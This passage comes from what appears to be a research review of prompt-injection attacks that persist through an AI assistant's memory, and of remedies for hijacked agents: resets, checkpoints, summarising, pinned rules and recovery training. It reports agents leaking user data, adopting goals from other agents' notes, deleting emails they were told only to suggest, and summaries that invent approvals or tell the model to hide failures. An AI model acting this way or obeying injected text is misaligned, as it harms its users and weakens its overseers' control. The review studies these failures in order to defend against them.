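### Attacks through a commercial assistant's memory

Security researchers have confirmed that an injected goal can persist across conversations in commercial products. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a 2024 demonstration by Johann Rehberger on ChatGPT's Mac app. Text from an untrusted source placed an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory. From then on, the app leaked the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, including those in new chats.

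OpenAI fixed the leak with an update to the app. But Futurism, a technology news site, quotes Rehberger as saying that websites and documents could still store arbitrary memories. The update therefore blocked one harmful use of stored instructions but did not stop attackers from storing new ones.

The cause of persistence is clearer here than in the game or the vending machine business. The new chats held no record of the earlier leaks, so the stored instruction is enough to explain why the leak continued. Self-reinforcement could still have occurred within each chat, but it was not necessary for the attack.

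Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They use the word "promptware" for prompts that make an AI application behave like malware. They distinguish two ways hostile text can return: it can stay in a document, email or calendar invitation until a search retrieves it, or in memory that the application loads every time. The table counts the cases they list individually.

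| How the attack persisted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside content that the application looks up again | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Memory that loads every time | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Code repository | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Current session only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No persistence listed | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| All cases | 3 | 12 | 21 |

The share of cases with persistence rose from none of three to 12 of 21. The list shows five cases for 2024, although the review's text also gives six. These figures reflect which attacks researchers chose to demonstrate and report, so they don't mean that over half of real attacks persist. Many cases are demonstrations with no victim. A case also counts as persistent if the hostile text can return, even if no one measured how often the assistant then obeyed it.

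An attack can cause serious harm without persisting. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to transfer $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Brodt and colleagues identify this theft as the first real financial loss among the attacks they reviewed, and they list no persistence for it.

In two of the 36 cases, the attacker could keep sending new instructions through the assistant. One attack stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep fetching commands from a page the attacker controlled. The other made Microsoft Copilot request new prompts from the attacker's server during a single session. In both, new hostile text kept arriving, as it did in AgentLAB, and the attacker could change the goal.

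In other cases, the hijacked agent ran code that installed ordinary malware, which maintained the attacker's access to the computer without further help from the model. Clearing the agent's transcript and memory would not have removed the malware.

### Companies that want an assistant to remember them

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports attempts outside the laboratory to plant something in AI assistants' memory. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to do this. The links typically sat behind a button offering to summarize a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prewritten request that also told it to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend.

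All 31 were legitimate businesses, including one that sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons help explain why so many companies used the method.

Microsoft counted attempts but not how many succeeded. Its researchers showed an assistant saving a made-up website as a trusted source, but their account of a finance chief who later receives a biased recommendation is hypothetical. They also say that results varied between assistants and over time, and some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked. A saved entry could last until the user found and deleted it or the company running the assistant blocked its effect.

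Unlike the supplier's email, these prompts arrive in the user's own message, so the assistant has good reason to treat them as the user's wishes.

### Notes that outlast a session

A goal can also pass from one agent to another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents working on separate tests left notes in shared storage, and other agents built on the notes and sometimes adopted the goals in them. OpenAI cleared the notes in early July 2026 while repairing the storage system, but agents resumed the practice within days.

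The notes let later agents continue earlier work, but other causes could have led many agents in the same direction. Wu and colleagues, who built RogueHandoff-20, point out that agents might have found the shared storage independently, through similar task materials or public information. Many of the agents were also stuck on tasks that no model had ever solved, so each had its own reason to look for outside help, even after the notes were gone.

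## Tests of resets, shorter histories, summaries and reminders

An operator who notices that the invoice assistant has forwarded a supplier document could wipe the transcript, return to an earlier point, keep only the latest steps, delete the hostile email, replace the history with a summary, or remind the assistant about the invoice. Researchers have tested versions of all these remedies, but mostly on agents that had not yet obeyed an attacker.

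### Starting again with an empty transcript

A full reset leaves the agent with only the user's original request in its context. It removes the email's text and the agent's record of forwarding, but not the files, memory entries and messages that the agent has created. When researchers cleared a simulated fund manager's transcript, its drift no longer increased with the time it had spent on its previous goal. But when other researchers cleared the conversation and left a preference for a risky tool in the agent's memory, the agent used that tool every time.

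*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) explains that clearing the messages should be enough if the agent only read things and went off course through a chance misstep. If the cause is still there, such as a hostile email in the inbox, the restarted agent will meet it again and needs a note about what went wrong. Clearing the messages also doesn't undo anything the agent has changed outside its context.

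Their recovery system uses a small language model that works backwards through the run from the step where the drift seems to have started. It checks each step against the task and lists any changes the agent made. It recommends a rollback only if the agent changed nothing, and otherwise refers the case to a person. It does not reverse any changes itself, and it needs a separate detector to estimate where the drift began.

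The note for the restarted agent has to describe the earlier failure, so the agent no longer starts with a completely clean context. Experiments are needed to test whether such a note protects the agent or gives it the idea again.

### Returning to a checkpoint

A checkpoint preserves the work the agent did before the attack. In *ELEPHANTAGENT*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves a coding agent's instructions, tool descriptions, session history and selected files after each completed query. It keeps a tamper-proof record of these states on separate hardware, so an attacker can't secretly swap in an older or altered version.

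In one test, an attacker had added an instruction to a software package's release notice, which the agent had to consult. Without the system, the instruction stayed in the agent's saved state in all 10 sessions. With the system, the instruction still got in, because it arrived through an ordinary tool call. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then examined the saved history and correctly identified the step at which the instruction had entered in all 10 sessions. The researchers restored the checkpoint before that step, and all 10 recoveries succeeded, with a median time of 1.8 seconds. GPT-6 Astra raised no alarm in 10 clean sessions.

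Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. The test measured only whether the hostile text was gone, not what the agent did next. Even a test of the agent's behaviour after the rollback could not show whether the text or the agent's steps after reading it had sustained a goal, because the rollback removes both.

Recovery depends on choosing the right checkpoint. If nobody notices the attack for a long time, the last clean state may be old, and restoring it discards the legitimate work done since. The saved state also excludes ordinary workspace files. When Jin and colleagues put the hostile text in one of those files, they again restored a clean history in all 10 trials. Restoring the history did not change the file, however, so an agent that reopened it would presumably read the same instruction.

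### Keeping only the latest steps

A sliding window removes the oldest text first, regardless of who wrote it. This helped a small model keep a running sum for longer, but the invoice assistant would lose the supplier's email while its record of the latest forwarding remained.

A short window can also make an agent much worse at its tasks. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. The agent completed 84% of the tasks with its full history but only 53% with just recent history. On the hardest tasks, its success rate fell from 70% to 19%. The task instruction stayed in the context throughout, so the agent had not simply lost its goal.

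The average number of steps also rose from 12 to 30, which suggests the agent was repeating work it could no longer see. An assistant in that position might reopen the supplier's email.

### Removing or isolating the hostile text

Two defences act on the hostile text and leave most of the agent's history unchanged. One, AgentSentry by Zhang and colleagues, replays an agent's next step with altered tool results. If the step depends on the hostile text, AgentSentry removes the instruction, keeps the useful information and lets the agent continue.

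In Wen and colleagues' AgentSys, the main agent specifies what information it needs, such as an invoice number and an amount, and an isolated worker agent extracts it without seeing the user's request. If the worker tries to take an action with outside effects, a separate model checks whether the action fits the task.

The table shows results on the AgentDojo benchmark, and each cell gives the undefended agent's rate first. The two studies define task success under attack differently. Zhang and colleagues count a task as successful only if the attack also failed.

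| Defence and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSentry, GPT-4o | 26.2%, then 0% | 50.4%, then 74.1% | 78.4%, then 76.3% |
| AgentSentry, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.9%, then 0% | 40.2%, then 71.7% | 72.2%, then 75.3% |
| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | 33.2%, then 0% | 57.7%, then 82.5% | 85.6%, then 80.4% |
| AgentSys, GPT-4o mini | 30.7%, then 0.8% | 48.3%, then 52.9% | 63.5%, then 64.4% |

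Both defences increase computation more than they reduce task completion. AgentSentry roughly doubled the time and tokens used on attacked tasks, and used 2.5 times as many tokens on ordinary tasks. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

How a defence responds to a suspected attack also affects how many tasks agents complete. In one set of tests, AgentSentry stopped every attack whether it cleaned the text and continued or ended the run, but agents completed 92% of their tasks when it continued and 55% when it ended the run. A version of AgentSys that cleaned every tool result reduced successful attacks to 0.2%, but agents then completed only 51% of tasks when there was no attack.

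These tests come closest to measuring recovery in a set of 48 longer runs, where the attacker wanted the agent to gather more information than its task required and include it in a legitimate message. The agent did the unwanted reading in the steps before the message. AgentSentry prevented the attack in 41 of the 48 runs, and the agents still completed the user's task. It does not roll back earlier steps, so these agents apparently recovered with some record of the unwanted reading still in their transcripts. However, AgentSentry also revises the agent's next action and can block it, so removing the injected text may not have been enough by itself.

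Across all 96 longer runs, 11 attacks succeeded, and protection weakened as more steps separated the hostile text from its effect. Cleaning also does not detect false facts. In a separate test of attacks designed to evade AgentSentry, the two that succeeded supplied a false recipient as ordinary data. If the supplier's email gave the attacker's address as the normal contact for invoices, there would be no instruction to remove.

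### How compaction works

The details of compaction vary between programs, but it usually works like this:

1. The program running the agent measures the transcript and starts compaction when it nears a set limit. One study set this at about 80% of a 128,000-token context window.
2. The program sends the older history to a model, often the same one that runs the agent, and asks for a summary. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the request used by Codex, which asks for progress, decisions, constraints, user preferences and remaining steps.
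3. The program deletes the older messages and inserts the summary. Some text may survive word for word. The method in *CompactionRL* (2026) gives the summariser the original task and keeps the agent's latest steps unchanged.
4. The agent continues from the shortened context. Codex introduces the summary as the work of another language model that started the task.
5. When the context fills up again, the model writes a new summary from the old one and the steps taken since.

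A summary can drop, keep or reword either the hostile text or the agent's own record, but it cannot undo changes outside the context. It can also add plans. Min and Chen collected 29 summary requests from widely used agent systems and found that 21 included a request for decisions or next steps. A model summarising the invoice run under such a request has to classify forwarding documents as something the assistant did once or something it should keep doing.

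### Rules that a summary leaves out

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still obey a rule after compaction. In one scenario, the agent's context contained a rule against emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of ordinary work, the user asked for an email to an outside recipient. Chen ran nine such scenarios with seven models, three times each.

With the full history, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke a rule in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 but zero for GLM-5.1. When given no rule, the models took the otherwise forbidden action in 47% of runs.

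The violations came from summaries that omitted the rule. In a broader set of runs, some with an attacker trying to influence the summary, the models never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary omitted it.

Chen confirmed the cause by editing the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted the rule, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summaries and in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's. The violation rate rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

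The remedy is to pin the rule by storing it separately and putting it back word for word after every compaction. Pinning returned violations to 0% for all seven models and took about 47 tokens. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of the similar actions that the rule allowed. But pinning does not settle who has the authority to change a rule. When a recent message falsely claimed to be an update from the operator, violations rose to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as impossible to override reduced this only to 10%.

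Pinning also works only if someone has stated the rule. The invoice assistant's user asked it to file an invoice and never mentioned sending documents to outsiders, so the program would have no rule about that to pin.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with users' instructions. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but after compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30. The summary had dropped the instruction to wait in 28 of those 30. In one example, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

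In broader tests, the summaries and other shortening methods kept only 17% of such conditions on average. Results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, kept between 7% and 98% depending on the kind of conversation. A separate step that collected the user's conditions and attached them to the summary kept more than 90% of them.

Losing a rule makes a hostile goal easier for an agent to pursue, though it doesn't mean the agent has adopted one. A summary could drop the user's restriction while keeping the attacker's request, which looks like unfinished work.

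### Summaries that change an agent's course

*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) studies a coding session in which an agent changed its plan after compaction. The user wanted text copied from a terminal to come out without stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, running Qwen3.8-27B, worked out how to intercept the program's copy function. Its context filled up before it had written the code, and after compaction it told the user that this approach was impossible.

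The researchers repeatedly restarted the session from just before compaction, with the same files, and varied only how the program shortened the history. The agent kept to its plan in 15 of 15 runs without compaction and in 13 of 35 with the default summary. It did so in 24 of 35 runs with a method that kept its visible messages and an abbreviated record of its tool calls. Another method, which kept less of the agent's own writing, did no better than the default summary, at 12 of 35.

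In 26 of the 35 default summaries, the summariser wrongly stated that the agent's approach could not work. Some agents then treated this as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" a claim that came only from the summary. With GPT-6.1 Terra, none of 20 runs kept to the plan after a default summary, compared with 14 of 20 after a version of the more complete record.

This is some of the better evidence that an agent's own record can sustain a goal, because the files and the user's request were the same in every run. The better method also gave the agent advice about its missing history and a tool for searching it, so the record was not the only difference. The agent still kept to its plan in 20 of 35 runs without the advice, and in 40 of 70 runs when the tool could not return its earlier reasoning.

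A faithful record could be a disadvantage for the invoice assistant. If it helps an agent continue a useful plan, it may also help a hijacked agent continue a harmful one, and a poor summary might end a hijack by accident. Woolford and Suzuki's study is only loosely comparable, because it covered a single session and the plan was one the user wanted.

### Whether a summary drops or adopts a hostile goal

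Few studies directly test what happens to an attacker's instruction when an agent's history is summarised. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested the summarising components of nine coding agents. In five of them, the attacker's text appeared in the summary as an instruction or approval from the user 87% to 100% of the time. These five convert the conversation to plain text before summarising it, which destroys the reliable record of who wrote what. The other four keep that record, and the attack never succeeded against them. Their summaries often still mentioned the attacker's text, but attributed it to a document the agent had read.

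A summary can therefore give an instruction more authority than it had before, since agents are supposed to follow their users over outside material. In a test of one complete product, the agent carried out the attacker's request about half the time after compaction, but never in matching sessions without the hostile text. In simulated runs with a full context window, the rate was about 20% to 40%. The attacker had designed the text to survive summarising, so an ordinary hostile email might survive less often.

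Dabirsiaghi also tested a check that compares everything a summary attributes to the user with the user's real messages. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content. Telling the summariser to ignore instructions in the history stopped only 13% to 25%.

Summaries can also contain false permissions when nobody is attacking. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave two small open models office and coding tasks with a fixed list of permitted actions. Each agent wrote a summary partway through, and a new copy of the model continued from it. In one set of tests, AI reviewers confirmed a false approval in 0.1% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 1.3% of those by gpt-oss-20b. These are minimum figures, because the reviewers read only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged.

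Half of the 42 false approvals that Chu traced followed a comment from someone without the authority to approve the action. Most of the others followed an approval that had since been withdrawn. The supplier's email is also a request from someone without that authority, so a summary could record it as an approval in the same way.

To test whether these sentences affected behaviour, Chu replaced them with neutral text and reran the next steps from the same starting point. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, though Chu had not planned this analysis in advance. The effect was smaller in a later set of 48 runs, where they fell from 17 to 11. Removing false restrictions had no clear effect in the planned test. The agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and 119 of 148 with the edited ones.

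Larger models write such sentences too. Chu cites OpenAI reports of models writing instructions to themselves in summaries from reinforcement learning. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's for instructions to hide failures or invent missing data.

Min and Chen found that up to 68% of the entries listed as open to-dos in summaries written by GPT-5.6 Luna had no basis in a tool result or an earlier summary. They then traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. In one case, the user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary listed the task as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had.

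Only about a fifth of the unsupported plans reappeared in the next summary, and 5% were still there three summaries later, but each new summary contained about four new ones. If the invoice assistant's summariser treated forwarding as the next step, the entry might soon disappear, or the model might keep adding it again from the same evidence.

Removing unsupported entries raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. But this filter would probably not stop an injected goal, because it keeps entries that have a source in a tool result, and the supplier's email is a tool result.

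None of these experiments started with an agent that had already obeyed a hostile instruction. A direct test would take transcripts in which the agent had obeyed by forwarding one document, generate many summaries of each, and count how many listed more forwarding as the next step. Repeating the test with the forwarding step removed from the transcripts would show whether the agent's own act made summaries more likely to list further forwarding.

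### Reminding the agent of the user's goal

A reminder adds a statement of the user's goal to the context but leaves the hostile text and the agent's record in place. Zhang and colleagues found that repeating the user's request lowered the average attack success rate from 26% to 19% for GPT-4o, from 39% to 26% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 33% to 30% for Qwen3-Max. Wen and colleagues found a larger drop for GPT-4o mini, from 31% to 15%, with almost no change in the number of tasks completed.

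A more specific reminder also has limits after compaction. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the user's condition in the first message after the summary. Unauthorised deletions still occurred in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30, even though the reminder named the forbidden action. Agents with and without the reminder had the same summaries, which may still have led them to delete emails.

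Pinned rules worked better in Chen's experiments than the single reminder did for the inbox agent, but the two studies used different models and tasks, and the pinned rules reappeared after every compaction. Repetition also helped when models lost count. A reminder before every message prevented errors that a single correction often failed to prevent.

A reminder to file the invoice is weaker than either of these, because it doesn't forbid forwarding documents. A warning about the email would forbid that, but someone has to identify the attack first.

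### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Carrier it reaches | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | Hostile text and the agent's record | A simulated fund manager's drift stopped increasing with the length of its earlier phase | The agent may read the source again, and outside changes remain |
| Return to a checkpoint | Hostile text, later steps and any files saved with them | Jin and colleagues restored a clean state in 10 of 10 trials | Discards later legitimate work and misses files outside the checkpoint |
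| Sliding window | Whatever is oldest in the context | A small model kept a running sum for longer | Keeps the newest compliant steps; success on AppWorld fell from 84% to 53% |
| Clean or isolate the hostile text | Hostile text | Attack success fell to 0% with AgentSentry and 0.8% with AgentSys | Leaves the agent's record; cleaning misses false facts and weakens in longer runs |
| Summary | May drop or reword the hostile text and the agent's record | Agents kept to their plan in 13 of 35 runs, against 15 of 15 without compaction (Woolford and Suzuki) | Can lose the user's rules or present hostile text as the user's instruction |
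| Pinned rule | None; restores a rule after each summary | Violations fell from 30% to 0% (Chen) | A false operator message raised violations to 17% |
| Reminder of the user's goal | None; adds text to the context | Attack success fell from 31% to 15% (Wen and colleagues) | The agent may pursue both goals, and 13 of 100 inbox sessions still had unauthorised deletions |

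## Tests of training for recovery

Resets, summaries and reminders change what an agent reads, while training changes how the model responds to it. A developer could train the invoice assistant never to obey the supplier's email, or train it to stop obeying the email once it has forwarded a document. The first is prevention training, which lowers the entry probability in the two-state model of a hijacked agent. The second is recovery training, which raises the exit probability. According to El Hamraoui and colleagues, most proposed defences against prompt injection aim at prevention.

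### How one score can hide the difference

Suppose an untrained assistant forwards at least one document in 30% of runs, and has a 10% chance of stopping after each document. Prevention training cuts the 30% to 10%. Recovery training leaves it at 30% but raises the chance of stopping to 50%. If the folder never runs out and an assistant that stops doesn't start again, the expected results are these:

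| Training | Runs that leak at least one document | Runs that leak at least three | Documents leaked per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 24% | 300 |
| Prevention | 10% | 8% | 100 |
| Recovery | 30% | 7.5% | 60 |

The recovery training would appear useless on a benchmark that counts a success after one document, and the two kinds of training would score almost the same on a benchmark that requires three documents.

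Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, split the probability of a harmful answer in a similar way:

P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given its first token)

If training cuts the first factor to zero, the model never gives the answer on its own, even if the second factor is 1. It looks safe until someone else supplies the first token.

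### Training on a model's own words

Recovery training began as a remedy for exposure bias. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) had a model read some of its own output during training. Before each prediction, the training program randomly chooses whether the model sees the true previous word or one it produced itself. The program nearly always chooses the true word at first, then gradually chooses the model's own words more often.

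On image captions, this raised a score for word overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Using only the model's own words from the start cut the score to 11.2. Mixing in random words instead raised it from 28.8 to 29.2, so a small part of the benefit may come from practice with any damaged text.

Scheduled sampling is a flawed way to train recovery because the correct next word always comes from the original text, whatever the model has just written. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a model that should write "I took a long walk" but has written "I took a walk". The target for the next word is still "walk", so the model is trained to repeat it. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that the method is also inherently sequential, since the model has to produce each word before the program can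 choose the next input.

Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. Their model wrote its own text and received a score for the whole result, so no fixed next word could conflict with what it had already written. Reinforcement learning from scratch failed because a model that writes at random almost never gets a useful score. So they trained the model normally first, then applied reinforcement learning to the last two or three words and extended it backwards until it covered the whole text. The table shows their scores, where higher is better.

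| Task | True words only | True and own words mixed | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Translation | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captions | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

The reinforcement learning also had an advantage because it trained on the same score that the test used. When the researchers rewarded summaries with a different score, the result was 15.1, still well above ordinary training. But these scores measure finished texts, so they don't show whether the models made fewer mistakes or recovered from more of them.

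### Answers that begin badly and turn safe

Qi and colleagues tested recovery directly by writing the start of a harmful answer for the model, so the result didn't depend on how often the model would start one itself. Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful answers to 330 harmful requests when it wrote its own opening. It continued harmfully in 42% of cases after being given five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57% after 40 tokens. The requests were the same throughout, so the difference looks like self-reinforcement within a single answer. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens.

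They explain why ordinary safety training leaves this gap. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill the gap either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

The researchers built 256 recovery examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time in training, the refusal came directly after the request. Otherwise, the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer came before the refusal, and the researchers trained the model only on the refusal. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep it helpful.

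| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful answers before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Ordinary answers became slightly worse. In comparisons with an older model, a judge preferred 49.5% of them, down from 51.8%. Attacks that find a misleading suffix for the request succeeded 18% of the time, down from 37% on the same set of requests. This drop doesn't show whether prevention or recovery improved, because the attacker has to get the model both to start the harmful answer and to continue it.

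Later work also extends training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its method suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. A model's internal state may also contain more of the information needed to stop than its answers suggest. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harmfulness grew clearer further into an answer, but mainly when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. An agent often begins a new turn after a tool result, so it may have more natural stopping points than a model partway through one long answer.

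### Learning to backtrack

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, taught models to abandon an unsafe answer and start again. The model can produce a special reset marker and then write a new answer, and the program shows the user only what follows the marker. The unsafe start stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, so the model has to recover with its mistake still in context, as a hijacked agent would.

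The researchers took pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request and cut off each unsafe answer at a point where a safety classifier already judged it unsafe. They trained the model to follow this fragment with the reset marker and the safe answer, but not to produce the fragment itself. They then trained it to prefer resetting over finishing an unsafe answer, and to prefer finishing a safe answer over resetting and writing an unsafe one.

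After the first round, which used only examples, Llama 3 8B backtracked in just 0.2% of safety tests. After the preference training, it did so in 49.9%. It gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of 1,033 harmful requests, compared with 5.3% for a model trained on the same data without backtracking. For Gemma 2 2B, the rate was 6.1% with backtracking and 10.6% without.

Llama's rate of backtracking was about ten times the comparison model's rate of unsafe answers, so the researchers conclude that Llama sometimes reset after a safe opening. On the safety tests, resets delayed the first usable word by about a second and cut the rate of useful output by 12%. The models almost never backtracked on ordinary tasks, and their helpfulness scores stayed about the same.

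A full reset discards good text when only one sentence in a long text is bad. The method in *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) returns to a chosen point and replaces the faulty passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a marker that specifies how far back to go. Both methods keep useful earlier work, as a checkpoint does for an agent, but they can undo only text, not actions an agent has already taken.

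### Recovery from a model's own unsafe reasoning

The recovery examples and the first backtracking method both relied on unsafe openings prepared before training began. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, collected them from the model's own reasoning as it trained:

1. The model reasons about a request and answers it. A separate guard model labels each point in the reasoning as safe or unsafe.
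2. If two tokens in a row look unsafe, the program cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe point and saves the fragment. It keeps the latest 256 fragments, so the stock follows the model's current failures.
3. Later training attempts start from these fragments. An attempt earns a reward if it ends in a safe answer to a harmful request, or in a safe answer that isn't a refusal to a harmless one.

The researchers trained three open reasoning models on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests. They compared Self-ReSET with supervised training on safe examples, the same reinforcement learning without saved fragments, and their own reconstruction of RECAP, which uses fixed unsafe openings. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers 56% of the time before training. This rose to 83% with plain reinforcement learning, 80% with RECAP and 95% with Self-ReSET.

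Qwen3-8B kept its ordinary abilities after the training. It complied with 96.4% of harmless requests that sound risky, down from 98.8%, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 60.0% to 62.3%. A typical training run for a model of 7 to 8 billion parameters took about 150 hours of computing on an H100 chip.

Zhang and colleagues also measured a recovery rate, the share of runs with unsafe reasoning that still ended in a safe answer. It was substantially higher with Self-ReSET than with the other reinforcement learning methods. Attack success rates don't measure recovery, but recovery rates are hard to compare between models because each covers a different set of runs. If a model rarely reasons unsafely, its rate may cover only the hardest cases, or false alarms. In a check of the guard against GPT-4o, 94% of the fragments the guard flagged were unsafe, but it missed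 904 other unsafe fragments among 2,935.

### Whether training flattens the slope

A stress test gives better evidence because it starts every run from unsafe reasoning of a set length. The table shows how often the models gave a safe answer after 50 tokens of unsafe reasoning and after the full reasoning.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
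| None | 13.7%, then 8.4% | 17.9%, then 13.0% | 7.5%, then 2.8% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 31.3%, then 11.5% | 52.8%, then 22.0% | 56.6%, then 40.6% |
| RECAP | 38.9%, then 14.5% | 72.4%, then 40.7% | 60.4%, then 40.6% |
| Self-ReSET | 74.8%, then 39.7% | 82.1%, then 63.4% | 87.7%, then 81.1% |

All three are reasoning models, and before training they rarely recovered from even a short stretch of unsafe reasoning. Thinking mode had kept Qwen3 models from copying wrong totals in the running sum, but those errors were in earlier answers, not in the reasoning itself.

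Plain reinforcement learning improved recovery even though its training attempts never started from a bad fragment. Early in training, the models' reasoning led to many unsafe answers, so some attempts presumably went wrong, then recovered and were rewarded. Prevention training can therefore teach some recovery if the model fails often enough during training.

Training could make recovery more likely at every length, or it could reduce the harm that each further stretch of bad reasoning does. In the many-shot experiments, these effects corresponded to changes in the starting level and the slope. Self-ReSET clearly raised the level in all three models, but its effect on the slope was mixed.

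Odds allow a fairer comparison between models that start at different levels. With Self-ReSET, the odds of a safe answer were 4.5 times lower after the full reasoning than after 50 tokens for the DeepSeek Qwen model, 2.6 times lower for the Llama model and 1.7 times lower for Qwen3-8B. With plain reinforcement learning, they were 3.5, 4.0 and 1.9 times lower. Compared with plain reinforcement learning, Self-ReSET therefore reduced the cumulative influence of past reasoning somewhat in the Llama model, little in Qwen3-8B and not at all in the DeepSeek Qwen model. The researchers describe recovery as stable at different depths, which fits Qwen3-8B but not the DeepSeek Qwen model, where the share of safe answers fell from 75% to 40%.

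Part of any slope may have causes other than the influence of past text. A model that starts from finished reasoning has little room left to reconsider before it answers. Self-ReSET also cuts its training fragments where the reasoning first turns unsafe, so the model gets less practice with reasoning that has continued long after going wrong.

Disguised reasoning remained much harder to recover from. In one test, the attacker supplied reasoning that made a harmful request look harmless step by step. Untrained models never gave a safe answer. With Self-ReSET, the DeepSeek Qwen model gave one 23.5% of the time and the Llama model 37%. The supplier's email similarly gives the assistant an innocent reason to forward documents.

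### Training on failed agent runs

Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, trained agents on their own failures, including runs in which the agents obeyed an injected instruction. Their method, FATE, gives the agent its failed run with feedback and asks it for eight corrected versions. FATE scores each version for security, usefulness, needless refusal and valid use of tools. It discards versions that are useless or refuse too much, and those that another version beats overall. The agent then trains on the best remaining versions, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

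The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo tasks that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Training or defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% |
| Imitating the failed runs | 83.4% | 10.8% |
| Longer ordinary training | 78.1% | 15.4% |
| Repairs without scoring | 62.1% | 28.1% |
| Repairs by a stronger model | 56.8% | 34.4% |
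| Tool filter, no training | 55.2% | 31.2% |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% |

Attacks still succeeded more than half the time with FATE, which stopped only slightly more of them than a simple tool filter did. Its clearer advantage was that agents finished more of their users' tasks. Success on tasks without an attack also rose, from 74% to 84%, and needless refusals fell from 10% to 8%. The main extra work is running and scoring eight repairs for every failure.

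FATE trains agents on repairs of failed runs, but these repairs don't show an agent recovering partway through a run, because the program resets the environment before testing each one. In one example, an agent had to copy a flight time from an email into a travel note, but prepared to send the note to an attacker instead. In the chosen repair, the agent starts over, opens the email, ignores the hostile footer and updates the note. The equivalent repair for the invoice assistant would contain no forwarded document, so it would show the assistant how to avoid the mistake but not how to stop after making one. The attack success rate covers the whole run, so it can't show whether the trained agents also became better at stopping after a mistake.

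### A wrong call followed by its correction

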